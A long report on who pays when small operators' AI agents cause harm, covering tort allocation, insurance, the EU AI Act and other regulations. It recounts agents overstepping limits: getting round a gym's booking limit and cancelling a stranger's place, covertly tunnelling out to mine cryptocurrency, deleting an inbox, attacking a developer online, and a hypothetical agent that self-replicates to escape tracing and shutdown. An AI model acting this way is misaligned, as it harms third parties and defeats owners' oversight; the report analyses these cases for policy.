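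Bird would probably owe the gym a duty of care, because he dealt with it directly and had given the agent access to his account. A court could find that he breached that duty by running the agent without an approval step, particularly if he asked about the waiting list after hearing that the agent had got round the booking limit. Interference with bookings is a foreseeable result of letting an unsupervised agent use a booking system, even if nobody would have guessed how it would happen.

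The company that made the booking software also looks careless, because it let any user cancel anyone's place. Without that flaw, the cancellation would have failed. The gym may also have a contract claim against the company, depending on the terms. The gym could argue that Anthropic's model should have refused to test a security flaw on a real person, but it would need to show that reasonable training would have prevented this, which would take expensive expert evidence. A claim against Steinberger for publishing OpenClaw would be weaker still.

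Bird could plausibly be responsible for about half of the $2,000 and the booking company for most of the rest, with a small share for Anthropic, if any, and nothing for Steinberger. In most Australian claims for financial loss caused by carelessness, each defendant pays only its own share, so the gym would have to sue both Bird and the booking company to recover most of its money. According to Axios, Bird asked to move up the waiting list before the agent cancelled the stranger's place, so his request helped to cause the loss. His share would be smaller if a court found that the agent had acted before he asked. Yao's approach would shift more of the loss to whoever left out a confirmation step. That could be OpenClaw's developers or Bird, who decided how much freedom the agent had.

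Several parts of this allocation are guesses about undecided law. No Australian court is known to have ruled on whether an agent's operator owes a duty to strangers online, how much care a hobbyist must take, or whether a model developer shares liability when its customer's agent breaks into something. The gym case is unlikely to resolve these questions, because paying a lawyer to write even one letter would cost more than the stranger lost.

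## What if the operator cannot pay or cannot be found?

A legal claim against an agent's operator is worth little if the operator has no money or nobody knows who they are. In both cases the victim bears the loss. Operators who don't expect to pay for an accident also have less reason to be careful.

### The judgment-proof operator

People are judgment-proof if they can't pay the damages a court would award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed how this weakens their incentive to take care. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have.

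Let x be the cost of taking care, p the chance of an accident (which falls as x rises), h the harm and y the operator's assets. Under strict liability, society and the operator want to minimise different sums:

society's cost = x + p × h

operator's cost = x + p × (y or h, whichever is smaller)

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm, perhaps by leaking a client's records, and that $2,000 worth of the operator's time would cut the chance to 0.2%. Expected harm would fall from $10,000 to $2,000, a reduction worth four times the cost of the operator's time. But if the operator has only $50,000, the damages they can expect to pay would fall from $500 to $100. They would be spending $2,000 to save $400, so they have no financial reason to do it.

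| Operator's assets | Saved by care under strict liability | Saved by care under negligence | Is $2,000 of care worth it to the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $400 | $500 | No |
| $225,000 | $1,800 | $2,250 | Only under negligence |
| $1 million | $8,000 | $10,000 | Yes |

Negligence gives operators a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a careful operator owes nothing under negligence, while under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely. This is a reason not to make whoever runs a model strictly liable for everything it does, at least when the operator has few assets. But negligence has this advantage only if courts can tell who took care, which is hard with agents.

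Judgment-proof operators also run agents that they shouldn't run at all. Suppose the agent in the example earns its owner $3,000 a year. Running it with care costs $2,000 and still leaves $2,000 of expected harm, so the $4,000 total exceeds what the agent earns. The owner with $50,000 keeps running it anyway, because he expects to pay only $500 in damages.

Cheap agents make this mismatch worse. A haulage firm that can cause a million-dollar crash owns lorries that a court can seize. The shop's invoicing agent costs less than $1,000 a year to run, and the shop's owner may need no other equipment. As agents get cheaper, people with fewer assets can run them, but leaking a client's records does just as much harm.

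Shavell's model includes only financial incentives, but many people also take care because they don't want to hurt anyone. Most operators could also pay for ordinary mishaps. Andrew Bird, for example, could probably have paid the gym $2,000. The problem is mainly rare, large losses and people who arrange to own nothing, such as by running an agent through a company with an empty bank account. Courts sometimes make the shareholders pay, but victims can't count on it.

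### When nobody can find the operator

Economists have often treated defendants who can't pay and defendants who can't be found as a single problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating them, which makes sense because being able to pay doesn't deter an operator who expects to stay hidden. If an operator with $1 million has only a 20% chance of being identified, taking care reduces their expected damages by $1,600 instead of $8,000, so they skip it too.

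Tracing an agent usually starts with an internet address in the victim's records. The address leads to a hosting company, which has the customer's name and payment card on file. But the host may be in a country that ignores the victim's court orders, the name may be false, or the card may be stolen.

Scott Shambaugh's first post on The Shamblog described the agent that attacked him as "of unknown ownership". Its operator later came forward but stayed anonymous, so Shambaugh would still have needed a name from GitHub or a model provider to pursue a claim. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, argues that sites see the agent but never the person behind it (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Sites can now use a scrambled identifier to act against one account behind a shared agent, which may stop the account but doesn't tell the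 victim whom to sue.

Someone who runs OpenClaw at home can delete the log that Yao wants courts to rely on. The victim may then be unable to show who set the agent's goal, even after finding the machine it ran on.

Cryptocurrency can both hide the operator and protect their money. Marino and Juels explain that balances belong to addresses rather than named people, and that generally nobody can freeze an account or reverse a payment. Operators are easiest to identify when they change their coins into ordinary money, because many exchanges must check their customers' identities. Issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, can also freeze funds. An operator who avoids both identity checks and stablecoins may be judgment-proof in practice, even if they are rich.

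### Agents without an owner

An agent can also keep running after its operator has lost interest, died or closed the company that ran it. At $80 a month, $5,000 of prepaid credit would keep the shop's agent running for more than five years, even if it earned nothing. Whoever launched it may still be liable, even though no one is reading its messages.

An agent that supports itself might be impossible to trace to an operator. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California knew whom to sue over the Hugging Face attack because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez contrasts this with Lucy, an imagined agent that might start on a teenager's laptop. Lucy creates a cryptocurrency wallet that only it controls, copies itself to a rented server and perhaps makes further copies, until nobody can tell where it came from. Lopez says that nobody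 has documented such a system, but that current technology would allow it.

The known cases each resemble part of Lucy's story. Marino and Juels describe Terminal of Truths, an agent with a wallet of tokens whose value rose to over $1 million after the agent promoted them. They also report that Alibaba researchers found an agent they were developing had opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency. This is closer to Lucy's case because nobody had asked the agent to acquire resources, but its developers discovered the activity and knew the agent was theirs.

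Many of the tools an agent would need to pay for its own hosting already exist. A payment standard called x402 lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, and a partnership between the agent framework ElizaOS and the Oasis network lets developers run agents on decentralised machines. An agent could plausibly combine such services, but neither case involved an agent that had left its owner and was paying for its own hosting, so this remains hypothetical.

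Even Lucy would need a computer to run on. If that computer is a rented server, its owner can switch it off once they know what the agent is doing. An agent on a decentralised network would be harder to stop, because there might be no single company able to shut it down.

### What insurers will cover

Liability insurance could pay what an operator can't, but people with few assets have little reason to buy it. In the earlier example, a careless operator has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, so full cover would cost at least $10,000 a year. For an owner with only $50,000, $9,500 of that premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay.

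Insurers also find it hard to price cover for agents. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li attributes this to sparse records of what agents did and behaviour that can differ from one run to the next. After an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, it was difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why.

Many agents can also fail together. Insurance works best when accidents are independent, like house fires in different towns, but thousands of operators may use the same model or skill. Li cites a review that had found 341 malicious items on ClawHub by February 2026, and those items had compromised more than 9,000 installations. Suppose an insurer charges 10,000 careful operators $2,000 a year for $1 million of cover each, or $20 million a year in total. If one bad update causes a full loss for 2% of them,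 the insurer owes $200 million, or ten years of premiums.

Existing types of business insurance could cover some claims. Li places leaked passwords under cyber cover. A binding settlement offer sent to the wrong person would come under errors-and-omissions cover, which professionals buy against costly mistakes. But since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording drafted by the data company Verisk. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, offers separate AI liability cover for small businesses, which may suit the shop owner.

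Someone who runs an agent as a hobby has fewer insurance options. For most people, the closest thing to cover is the liability section of a home insurance policy, which typically pays for injury and physical damage. Agents mostly cause financial loss, lost data or harm to reputations, so a private operator should assume they aren't covered unless the insurer confirms in writing that they are.

### Who else could pay?

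If few operators would buy insurance voluntarily, a government could require it or find another way to fund compensation. The main options differ in whether they prevent harm or only pay for it afterwards.

| Remedy | Who pays | Does it encourage care? | Hobbyists and open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Operators | Yes, if insurers can check precautions | Prices some hobbyists out; hard to enforce at home |
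| Minimum assets | Operators, who must own enough to take part | Excludes those with least reason to take care | Excludes most hobbyists |
| Deposit | Operators | Only up to the size of the deposit | Affordable if small; home users can avoid it |
| Compensation fund | Whoever pays the levy or tax | Not by itself | Light burden on both |
| Residual liability for hosts and providers | Providers, and customers through prices | Yes, where providers can see and restrict agents | Dearer hosting and more refusals |
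| Residual liability for open-weight developers | Developers | Mainly before release | May stop free releases |

**Compulsory insurance** works best when the insurer can see how careful the operator is. A fair premium for $1 million of cover might be $10,000 for a careless operator and $2,000 for a careful one, so an operator who spent $2,000 on care would cut its premium by $8,000. If the insurer can't tell careful operators from careless ones, full cover removes the financial reason to be careful. Even the operator with $1 million, who would have been careful without insurance, might stop.

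Insurers can check a safety device more easily than a person's behaviour. They could verify that an agent has a spending limit or needs approval before each payment, but not that the owner reads each request before approving it.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that requiring cover for less than the whole harm is often better, because some people whose activity is worthwhile can't afford the premium for full cover. In the example, $250,000 of cover would cost $500 if the operator takes care and $2,500 if not. The $2,000 saving, together with the operator's own money at risk, is enough to make care worthwhile. But the victim of a $1 million accident would still recover less than a third of the loss.

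The insurance rule would also need enforcing. Police can check whether a car is insured, but people can download a model without showing proof of insurance. A provider could ask for proof, but that might push uninsured operators towards running open-weight models on their own computers.

**A minimum-asset rule** would let only people with enough assets at stake run agents. If the minimum were $250,000, every operator in the example who qualified would have reason to take care, but most students and many shops would be excluded. Shavell objects that such rules exclude people who could pay for the harm they are expected to cause but not for the worst case.

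The case for barring operators who can't pay damages is stronger when operators control how bad an accident gets. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh found that a complete ban on such people could be the best policy in that situation. An operator with only $50,000 would lose all of it whether the damage was $100,000 or $1 million, and so gains nothing by limiting the harm. But unlike many other dangerous activities, agents can be given a cheap technical limit, such as a cap on transfers, that contains some of the damage even if the owner doesn't care. Requiring the cap would be less drastic than banning the operator.

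**A deposit** makes some of an operator's money easy to reach, though it doesn't give poor operators more to lose. If a host held $500 from each customer, it could pay a victim even if nobody could find the operator. A deposit that small would give operators little reason to prevent rare disasters, since cutting the chance of one by 0.8 percentage points would save the operator only $4 on average. It would do more to prevent frequent mishaps. If turning on approvals cut the yearly chance of a $500 loss from 20% to 10%, the operator would save an average of $50 a year.

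**A compensation fund** could pay victims even when the operator can't be traced or the agent has no owner. New Jersey has had a similar fund, with contributions from motor insurers, for people injured by drivers who can't pay. A fund could also be cheaper than lawsuits for small claims. Shavell cites a 2002 American study in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid, and much of the rest went to lawyers. But careful operators would subsidise careless ones unless the fund charged careless operators more, and a levy on hosted models would collect nothing from people who run models at home.

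**Residual liability** makes a company pay whatever the operator can't. In the example, a provider would face $9,500 of expected liability from a careless customer with $50,000, and $1,900 from a careful one. It would gain $7,600 by making sure its customer took care, which is more than the $2,000 the precautions cost. Shavell found that this kind of liability works best when the company can observe the person whose harm it pays for. It therefore suits a hosted model's provider better than an ordinary server host, which sees much less of what its customers do.

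The same rule is much harsher for a developer who publishes a model's parameters. If unpaid damages averaged $20 a year per operator, a hosted provider could add $20 to each annual bill, but a developer who offers the model as a free download couldn't pass the cost on to its users this way. The developer could test the model more thoroughly before release, but couldn't supervise anyone using it afterwards. A small research group might decide not to release its model.

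Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, discuss holding developers liable because people who misuse AI may be unable to pay damages. They give the example of terrorists, whom a damages award would hardly deter. They recommend strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and larger punitive damages to address uninsurable catastrophes. These proposals are easier to justify for a company selling a powerful hosted model than for a volunteer giving away a small one.

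The most reasonable combination would make hosted providers liable when the operator cannot pay or cannot be found, require insurance for agents that handle other people's money or search their systems for flaws, and use a modest fund for victims who can't find anyone to sue. It would still leave a gap for models that operators run at home, because no hosted provider is involved. Shavell notes that the threat of prison can deter people who have no money, but this helps only if the authorities can find them and what they did is a crime.

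### A credit record for agents

Lopez proposes a credit system for AI to deal with agents like Lucy, and rejects both destroying every ownerless agent and waiting to find out whether it is conscious. The AI Rights Institute, which Lopez founded, sets out a related plan in *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe*. The institute would record how AI systems behave and tie their reputations to their access to computing power, which they need. It would later make qualifying AI systems themselves legally liable. According to Agent Community, a directory, agents that become uninsurable under the institute's model would lose access to hosting or financial services.

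The institute is building a registry, RNWY, where an agent with a good history would get better terms and one with no history would pay more or be locked out. Related standards already exist for agents on blockchains. Digital Bytes, a newsletter, says that agents now have the equivalent of credit files, but that victims still have no one to sue.

Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026) describes law professor Wulf Kaal's analysis of when the prospect of losing such a record could deter an agent. If a record is worth $1,000 in future business and the agent has a 30% chance of being caught, misconduct costs it $300 on average, so an offence that earns less isn't worthwhile. If there is also a 50% chance that someone will wrongly destroy the record however the agent behaves, the deterrent falls to $150. Kaal concludes that a high enough risk of wrongful destruction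 can eliminate the deterrent, so it matters who can prevent it.

Kaal also considers whether a record could make an agent accept being paused. It could, if the agent keeps the record, can resume later and has goals that can wait. An indefinite pause weakens or even reverses this incentive, which is a serious limitation because people investigating a dangerous agent may not know when or whether they can safely restart it.

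All of this assumes that the agent acts to protect its future opportunities. The shop's invoicing agent may not, in which case a bad record would mostly affect its owner, who could delete the agent and start another. AI Frontiers points out that agents can also be split into versions, cloned or merged, which makes it unclear which copy should inherit the record. RNWY warns that a fraudster could buy trusted agents, cheat people and vanish. It proposes records that can't be transferred, but someone could still sell the password to the account that controls the agent.

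Two readers who replied to the institute's post warned that reputation systems could become coercive if the wrong people controlled them or if low scores shut agents out. Shutting agents out would also affect the people who run them. A hobbyist's new agent has no history, so it would look the same as one a fraudster just created to escape a bad record.

The institute opposes making hosts alone liable because it thinks this would push rogue agents underground. But its plan also depends on hosts, since a bad record has little effect if a server company abroad will rent to anyone. The institute accepts that people who supply computing power to malicious agents could be liable. That part of the plan could work without giving agents any legal status.

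Making the agents themselves liable could leave victims worse off. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that granting personhood to today's most advanced AI would be unjustified and disastrous. A more ordinary danger is that an operator with $50,000 could put $100 in an agent's wallet and tell victims to sue the agent. Unless the operator also stayed liable, the law would let anyone quickly set up a defendant with too little money to pay damages.

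## Which rules apply to small operators now?

Courts and insurers deal with the damage an agent causes after it happens. Some rules apply beforehand and set out what an operator must disclose, document or avoid. How much an operator must do depends on who it is. It could be a hobbyist who runs a personal OpenClaw agent at home, a travel firm with five staff whose agent answers customers and changes their bookings, or a developer who trains an open-weight model to stop refusing requests and then offers it online.

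Few of the rules written for AI apply to these three operators. Most of the laws that do apply are older ones on hacking, fraud, privacy and consumer protection. IMDA's group in Singapore points out that laws targeting an outcome without naming a technology also cover people who act through agents.

### Provider or deployer?

Under the European Union's AI Act, an operator's duties depend largely on whether it is a provider or a deployer. Both definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act after the July 2026 changes. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. One firm can be both, because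 putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The Act also applies to operators outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the Act's ordinary definitions of AI systems and models cover them, but calls the Commission's thinking on agents preliminary.

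Article 50, on transparency, is the rule most likely to affect an everyday agent, and it has applied since 2 August 2026. If a system deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add that an agent must disclose whom it is acting for. If the provider can't tell whether an agent will meet people, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet them. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

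### The hobbyist

A person who uses an agent for purely personal purposes, such as booking a dentist appointment, has no deployer duties under the Act. The European Commission applies this exclusion even to someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. The exclusion ends when the activity becomes professional, which includes anything that regularly brings in money. A hobbyist whose agent resells concert tickets every month is therefore a deployer.

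The personal-use exclusion covers only deployers, so it doesn't release whoever provided the agent. With OpenClaw, it is hard to say who the provider is. Suppliers of free and open-source components have no duties under Article 50 if the component isn't itself an AI system, and a framework without a model arguably isn't one. The hobbyist completes the system by connecting a model, which looks like developing a system and putting it into service for one's own use. Read literally, that could make the hobbyist a provider. But a provider must also act under its own name or trademark, which hardly describes someone setting up an assistant at home. Most likely, nobody has a duty to make the agent identify itself when it writes to a gym or a restaurant.

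The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), like the AI Act, exempts purely personal activity. But in *Lindqvist* (2003) the Court of Justice held that the equivalent exemption in the earlier data protection law did not cover publishing other people's details on an open website. If Rathbun's operator had lived in Europe and run the agent as a hobby, the AI Act would probably have imposed no deployer duties for the attack on Scott Shambaugh. The GDPR could still have applied to the post, and a national data protection authority could have ordered its removal. Criminal law on hacking and civil law on defamation would also have applied.

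### The five-person firm

The travel firm's duties depend on whether it buys an agent or builds one. If it buys a finished agent and uses it unmodified, the seller is the provider and must build in the disclosure. The firm is a deployer and must label any deepfakes it publishes, as well as any AI-written text it publishes on matters of public interest without human review. These labelling duties don't apply to a chat about a delayed flight.

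If the firm assembles its own agent and runs it under its own name, it becomes a provider. It must make the agent identify itself and mark generated text in a form that machines can detect, with exceptions such as standard editing. Agents on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. A five-person travel firm can't develop its own watermark, so it depends on the company that trained the model. The European Commission encourages model developers to build marking in, but Article 50 doesn't require companies that supply only the model to do so.

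Either way, the firm has a duty to train its staff, which the July amendments softened. Previously, it had to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy as far as possible. Under the new text, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it must take measures to "support the development" of literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

National market surveillance authorities would handle most enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the EU's AI Office is responsible only if the same company provides both the model and the system, or the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. If the travel firm used an agent that OpenAI had built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI and a national authority would supervise the firm.

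Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure is the limit, so a firm with a turnover of €600,000 could pay at most €18,000.

The Act's heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems, but a firm can create one without noticing. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* gives the example of an agent that summarises internal documents, a use that carries few duties. If the agent is then connected to hiring records and asked to rank applicants, the new use may be high-risk. If the travel firm did this with an agent that someone else had sold for a low-risk purpose, the firm would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to manage risks, write technical documentation and run a quality management system.

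The original provider would then have to supply documentation, technical access and information about known failure modes, unless it had "clearly specified" that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Most sellers will presumably specify this, which would leave the firm to document a system whose workings it can't see.

The amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Small firms can file simplified documentation and run a simpler quality management system. The original Act already offered the simpler quality system to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, and the July amendments extended it to larger small businesses. The extension will make little difference to the travel firm, which already qualified.

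Most of these duties also don't apply to a high-risk agent that was already in use before its deadline, unless its design later changes significantly. An operator can replace an agent's model in an afternoon, and authorities will have to decide whether that is a significant design change.

The AI Act doesn't require the travel firm to test its ordinary customer agent, cap what the agent can spend or make it ask before cancelling someone's holiday. Other EU laws fill part of the gap. Panai, Feliciano and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that providers of agents also have duties under the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. The GDPR requires firms of any size to secure customers' data appropriately, so leaving OpenClaw's gateway open to the internet could violate it.

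### The developer who alters a model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Someone who alters such a model takes on its developer's duties only in exceptional cases. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the alteration must take more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Hardly any small operator will come near that. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

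operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose the original model has 30 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. That took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so the one-third threshold is 6 × 10²³. Training the model on another 10 million tokens, probably more than enough to weaken its refusals, takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is a millionth of the original computation, and whoever alters the model would have to do over 300,000 times as much to reach the threshold.

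If nobody has published the original figure, a fixed threshold applies. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* gives it as one-third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model and one-third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. The alteration in the example is still more than 18,000 times too small to meet the threshold.

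Which rules apply depends more on the form in which the developer releases the model than on how much the developer trained it. If the developer adapts a complete AI system with new training data and puts it into service under a new name, the European Commission treats the developer as the provider of a new system. A finished assistant would therefore have to identify itself as an AI to the people it deals with. This requirement would not cover model parameters released on their own under a free licence, because they are only a component.

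The open-source exemption covers free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to Article 50, so giving away a customer-service agent doesn't remove the duty to disclose that it is AI. A separate exemption frees developers of free general-purpose models from some duties. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that developers lose this second exemption if they charge for commercial use. Models with systemic risk never qualify for it. The developer in the example doesn't need it, because they are far below the threshold and have no model duties.

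One prohibition could still apply to this developer. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may place on the EU market an AI system that foreseeably produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards against doing so. The ban applies even if the system is free, and however little training the alteration took. A developer who removed those safeguards from an image generator and offered the result as a working app would break the Act.

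No comparable rule covers an agent altered to break into computers. A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise distributing programs designed or adapted mainly for hacking, but only if the distributor intends someone to use them for that. Police would have to prove intent, and a developer could say, perhaps truthfully, that the model was for security testing.

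### An Act designed for other kinds of AI

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that these gaps come from the Act's design. The drafters assumed that an AI system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that people in distinct roles can divide responsibility for it. But an agent can gain a tool or a memory at any time, and the people who share responsibility for it may each see only part of it.

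They find three weaknesses in the Act that matter for small operators. Whether an agent is high-risk depends partly on its intended use, which is hard to pin down for software that can attempt almost any task. Relatively little of the Act addresses malicious misuse. And requiring providers to share information doesn't solve the "problem of many hands", where responsibility is spread across several parties, because a model developer can't foresee every risk that appears once someone connects its model to particular tools.

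Draft guidelines from May 2026 partly address the first criticism. They treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses from its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the rest of the material suggests that such uses are feasible. This could stop a company from advertising an agent as able to do everything while excluding hiring in the small print. It has less effect on a volunteer framework with no sales material.

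The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of models with systemic risk focuses much more on misuse and calls for extensive safeguards and cybersecurity. A small operator benefits from those safeguards when it uses a hosted model, but it can remove some of them if it downloads a model instead.

Gardhouse and colleagues mostly analyse agents that are high-risk and run on a model with systemic risk, the combination that carries the most duties. An invoicing agent on a small downloaded model meets neither condition. If the Act fits badly even where its rules are strictest, it can hardly be the main protection against agents that those rules don't cover.

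### The United States

America's AI-specific rules focus on companies that train the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", who have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general enforces the law. Fine-tuning counts towards a model's total, but a person becomes a frontier developer only if they use that much computing power themselves. The developer in the example used about 55 million times less than the threshold.

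The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and its commitments are for large AI companies, so it doesn't bind someone running OpenClaw at home. The leading bills in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, also target frontier AI developers, and none had become law by early December 2026.

General laws have no such thresholds. A hobbyist who deliberately uses an agent to enter someone's system without permission commits a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and one who uses it to cheat people over the internet commits wire fraud. Both crimes require intent, so they seldom cover harm that an agent does without being asked. Hacking victims can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but in most cases only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. The gym in the earlier example spent $2,000 checking its bookings, so it couldn't sue under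 the act.

More rules apply to the travel firm. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices by a company of any size, so the firm can't let its agent invent discounts. Under the CAN-SPAM Act, marketing emails need accurate sender information, a postal address and a way to opt out. Each email that breaks the rules can cost more than $50,000, so letting an agent send thousands of emails unsupervised is a serious risk. California also forbids deceiving people about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something. Under the state's AB 316, the firm can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the agent acted autonomously.

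Unlike other general laws, privacy law does not cover everyone. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and California's applies only to businesses that have annual revenue above about $26.6 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. The travel firm probably meets none of these conditions, so its customers would have to rely on the FTC, data breach laws and whatever the firm promised them.

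### Singapore, Australia and China

Small operators could use the advice on agents that Singapore and Australia have issued. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which IMDA launched in January 2026, is voluntary and is for organisations that deploy agents, whether built or bought. It advises them to choose suitable tasks and limit an agent's access to tools and data before it starts. It also advises them to decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do and how to use it responsibly. The travel firm could follow most of this in a few days. Limiting access and requiring approvals make just as much sense for a hobbyist, though the framework isn't written for one.

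Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD, addressed individuals and small businesses directly in its August 2026 notice about the gym case. ASD advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not to give them broad access or authority to make decisions. It also advises that a person review and approve what an agent does, particularly when the agent deals with another company's service or could affect other users, both of which were true of Andrew Bird's agent.

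The notice also advises businesses affected by agents. Those that develop websites and online services should scan their software for flaws and check users' identities properly, with security practices that suit their size and risk. Following this advice would have prevented the cancellation even if Bird had ignored all the advice to individuals. The notice is not binding, so ignoring it carries no fine, but a court might consider it when deciding what a reasonable operator would have done.

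China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to any individual or company that offers a service to the public, with no minimum for computing power or revenue. A developer who let the Chinese public use an altered model through an app would be responsible for what the model generated, and would have to stop illegal content and report it. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. The exemption for organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public would cover a travel firm's internal assistant, but probably not an agent that chats with its customers. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

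### Should small operators be exempt?

Thresholds based on size miss the three example operators by a wide margin.

| Rule | Where it starts | The example operator |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for altering a model | One-third of the original training computation | Developer: one-millionth |
| SB 53, basic duties | 10²⁶ operations | Developer: 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| SB 53, fullest duties | Also $500 million in annual revenue | Developer: a hobby or small business |
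| California's privacy law | About $26.6 million in revenue, or one of two tests based on data | Travel firm: under $1 million |

There are good reasons for this. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that many European businesses modify existing models instead of building their own, and that those making small changes should not be "unduly burdened". Paperwork costs much the same for everyone. If a safety report takes 100 hours at $50 an hour, the $5,000 bill is nearly 1% of revenue for a firm that takes in $600,000, but 0.001% for one that takes in $500 million. The large company also has staff to write it. Authorities couldn't read millions of such reports, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments have the expertise and money to oversee even the agents already covered.

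Rules for large developers can also protect people from small operators. Training a hosted model to refuse to help with fraud protects the public from every customer who might ask for that help, without adding paperwork for hobbyists.

The argument against size thresholds is that an operator's size is becoming a worse guide to what it can do. Models that run on a home computer are only about a year behind the best, and the small models in the Fudan University phone tests completed most of the misuse tasks and refused none. A threshold based on the amount of computation used in training can also miss dangerous changes, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power and may make the model much more useful to a criminal. A leak of passport details also harms a customer just as much when the firm has only five employees.

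Size is therefore a sensible basis for deciding who writes reports, but what an agent is allowed to do would be a much better basis than size for requiring precautions. An agent that can spend other people's money, publish under its own name or change strangers' records could be required to have an approval step and a spending limit, whoever runs it. Both cost little, and the travel firm could set them up in an afternoon. The EU's high-risk list partly takes this approach because it depends on use. But it covers areas such as hiring, education and justice, so an agent with the password to a company's bank account can fall outside it.

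A rule for altered models could apply to any developer who removes safeguards and offers the result to the public, however little computing power that took. The developer might have to describe what they changed and how the model behaved in a few standard tests. Safety researchers, who sometimes have good reason to study a model without refusals, could comply in a day or so. Someone who uploads a model anonymously would ignore the rule, so it would work only if hosting sites asked for the description before publishing a model.

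## What can be checked when no large developer is watching?

A developer that publishes a model can't tell who is running a copy at home or refuse their requests. But an agent that never connects to anything outside its own computer can do little direct harm to strangers. To send an invoice or book a class, an agent has to use a service that somebody else runs, and its operator probably got the framework and skills from somebody else too. Each of those people and companies can see a small part of what the agent does and can set conditions.

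### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three measures for finding out who uses agents, where, how and why. It begins with the easy case, in which a company runs the agent or its model for customers. That company has access to all the model's inputs and outputs, so it can adopt all three measures by itself.

An agent identifier is a label attached to what an AI agent sends, such as a watermark on an image or an extra line at the top of a request to another company's software, like those web browsers already add. The label may show only that an AI agent is involved. If it identifies a particular agent, it can also link to an "agent card", which records the model's test results and past incidents, the agent's tools, permissions and goal, and the people and companies behind it.

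Suppose the shop's agent starts sending fraudulent payment requests. A victim reports one to a regulator, who finds the identifier in the payment record, looks up the card and asks the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down. This works only if nobody can fake the identifier. To prevent that, the company can sign it with a secret key, and anyone who receives it can check the signature with the matching public key.

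In real-time monitoring, a program checks each action as it happens and can block it. This suits clear rules, such as a spending cap, a forbidden tool or a ban on sending out card numbers. The program can also compare agents, because thousands moving money at once could overload a bank even if each transfer is harmless on its own. If something looks wrong, the company can pause the agent until its user confirms the action, as banks do with odd card payments. The company can do all this without keeping any data, just as a messaging service can delete an abusive message without storing the conversation.

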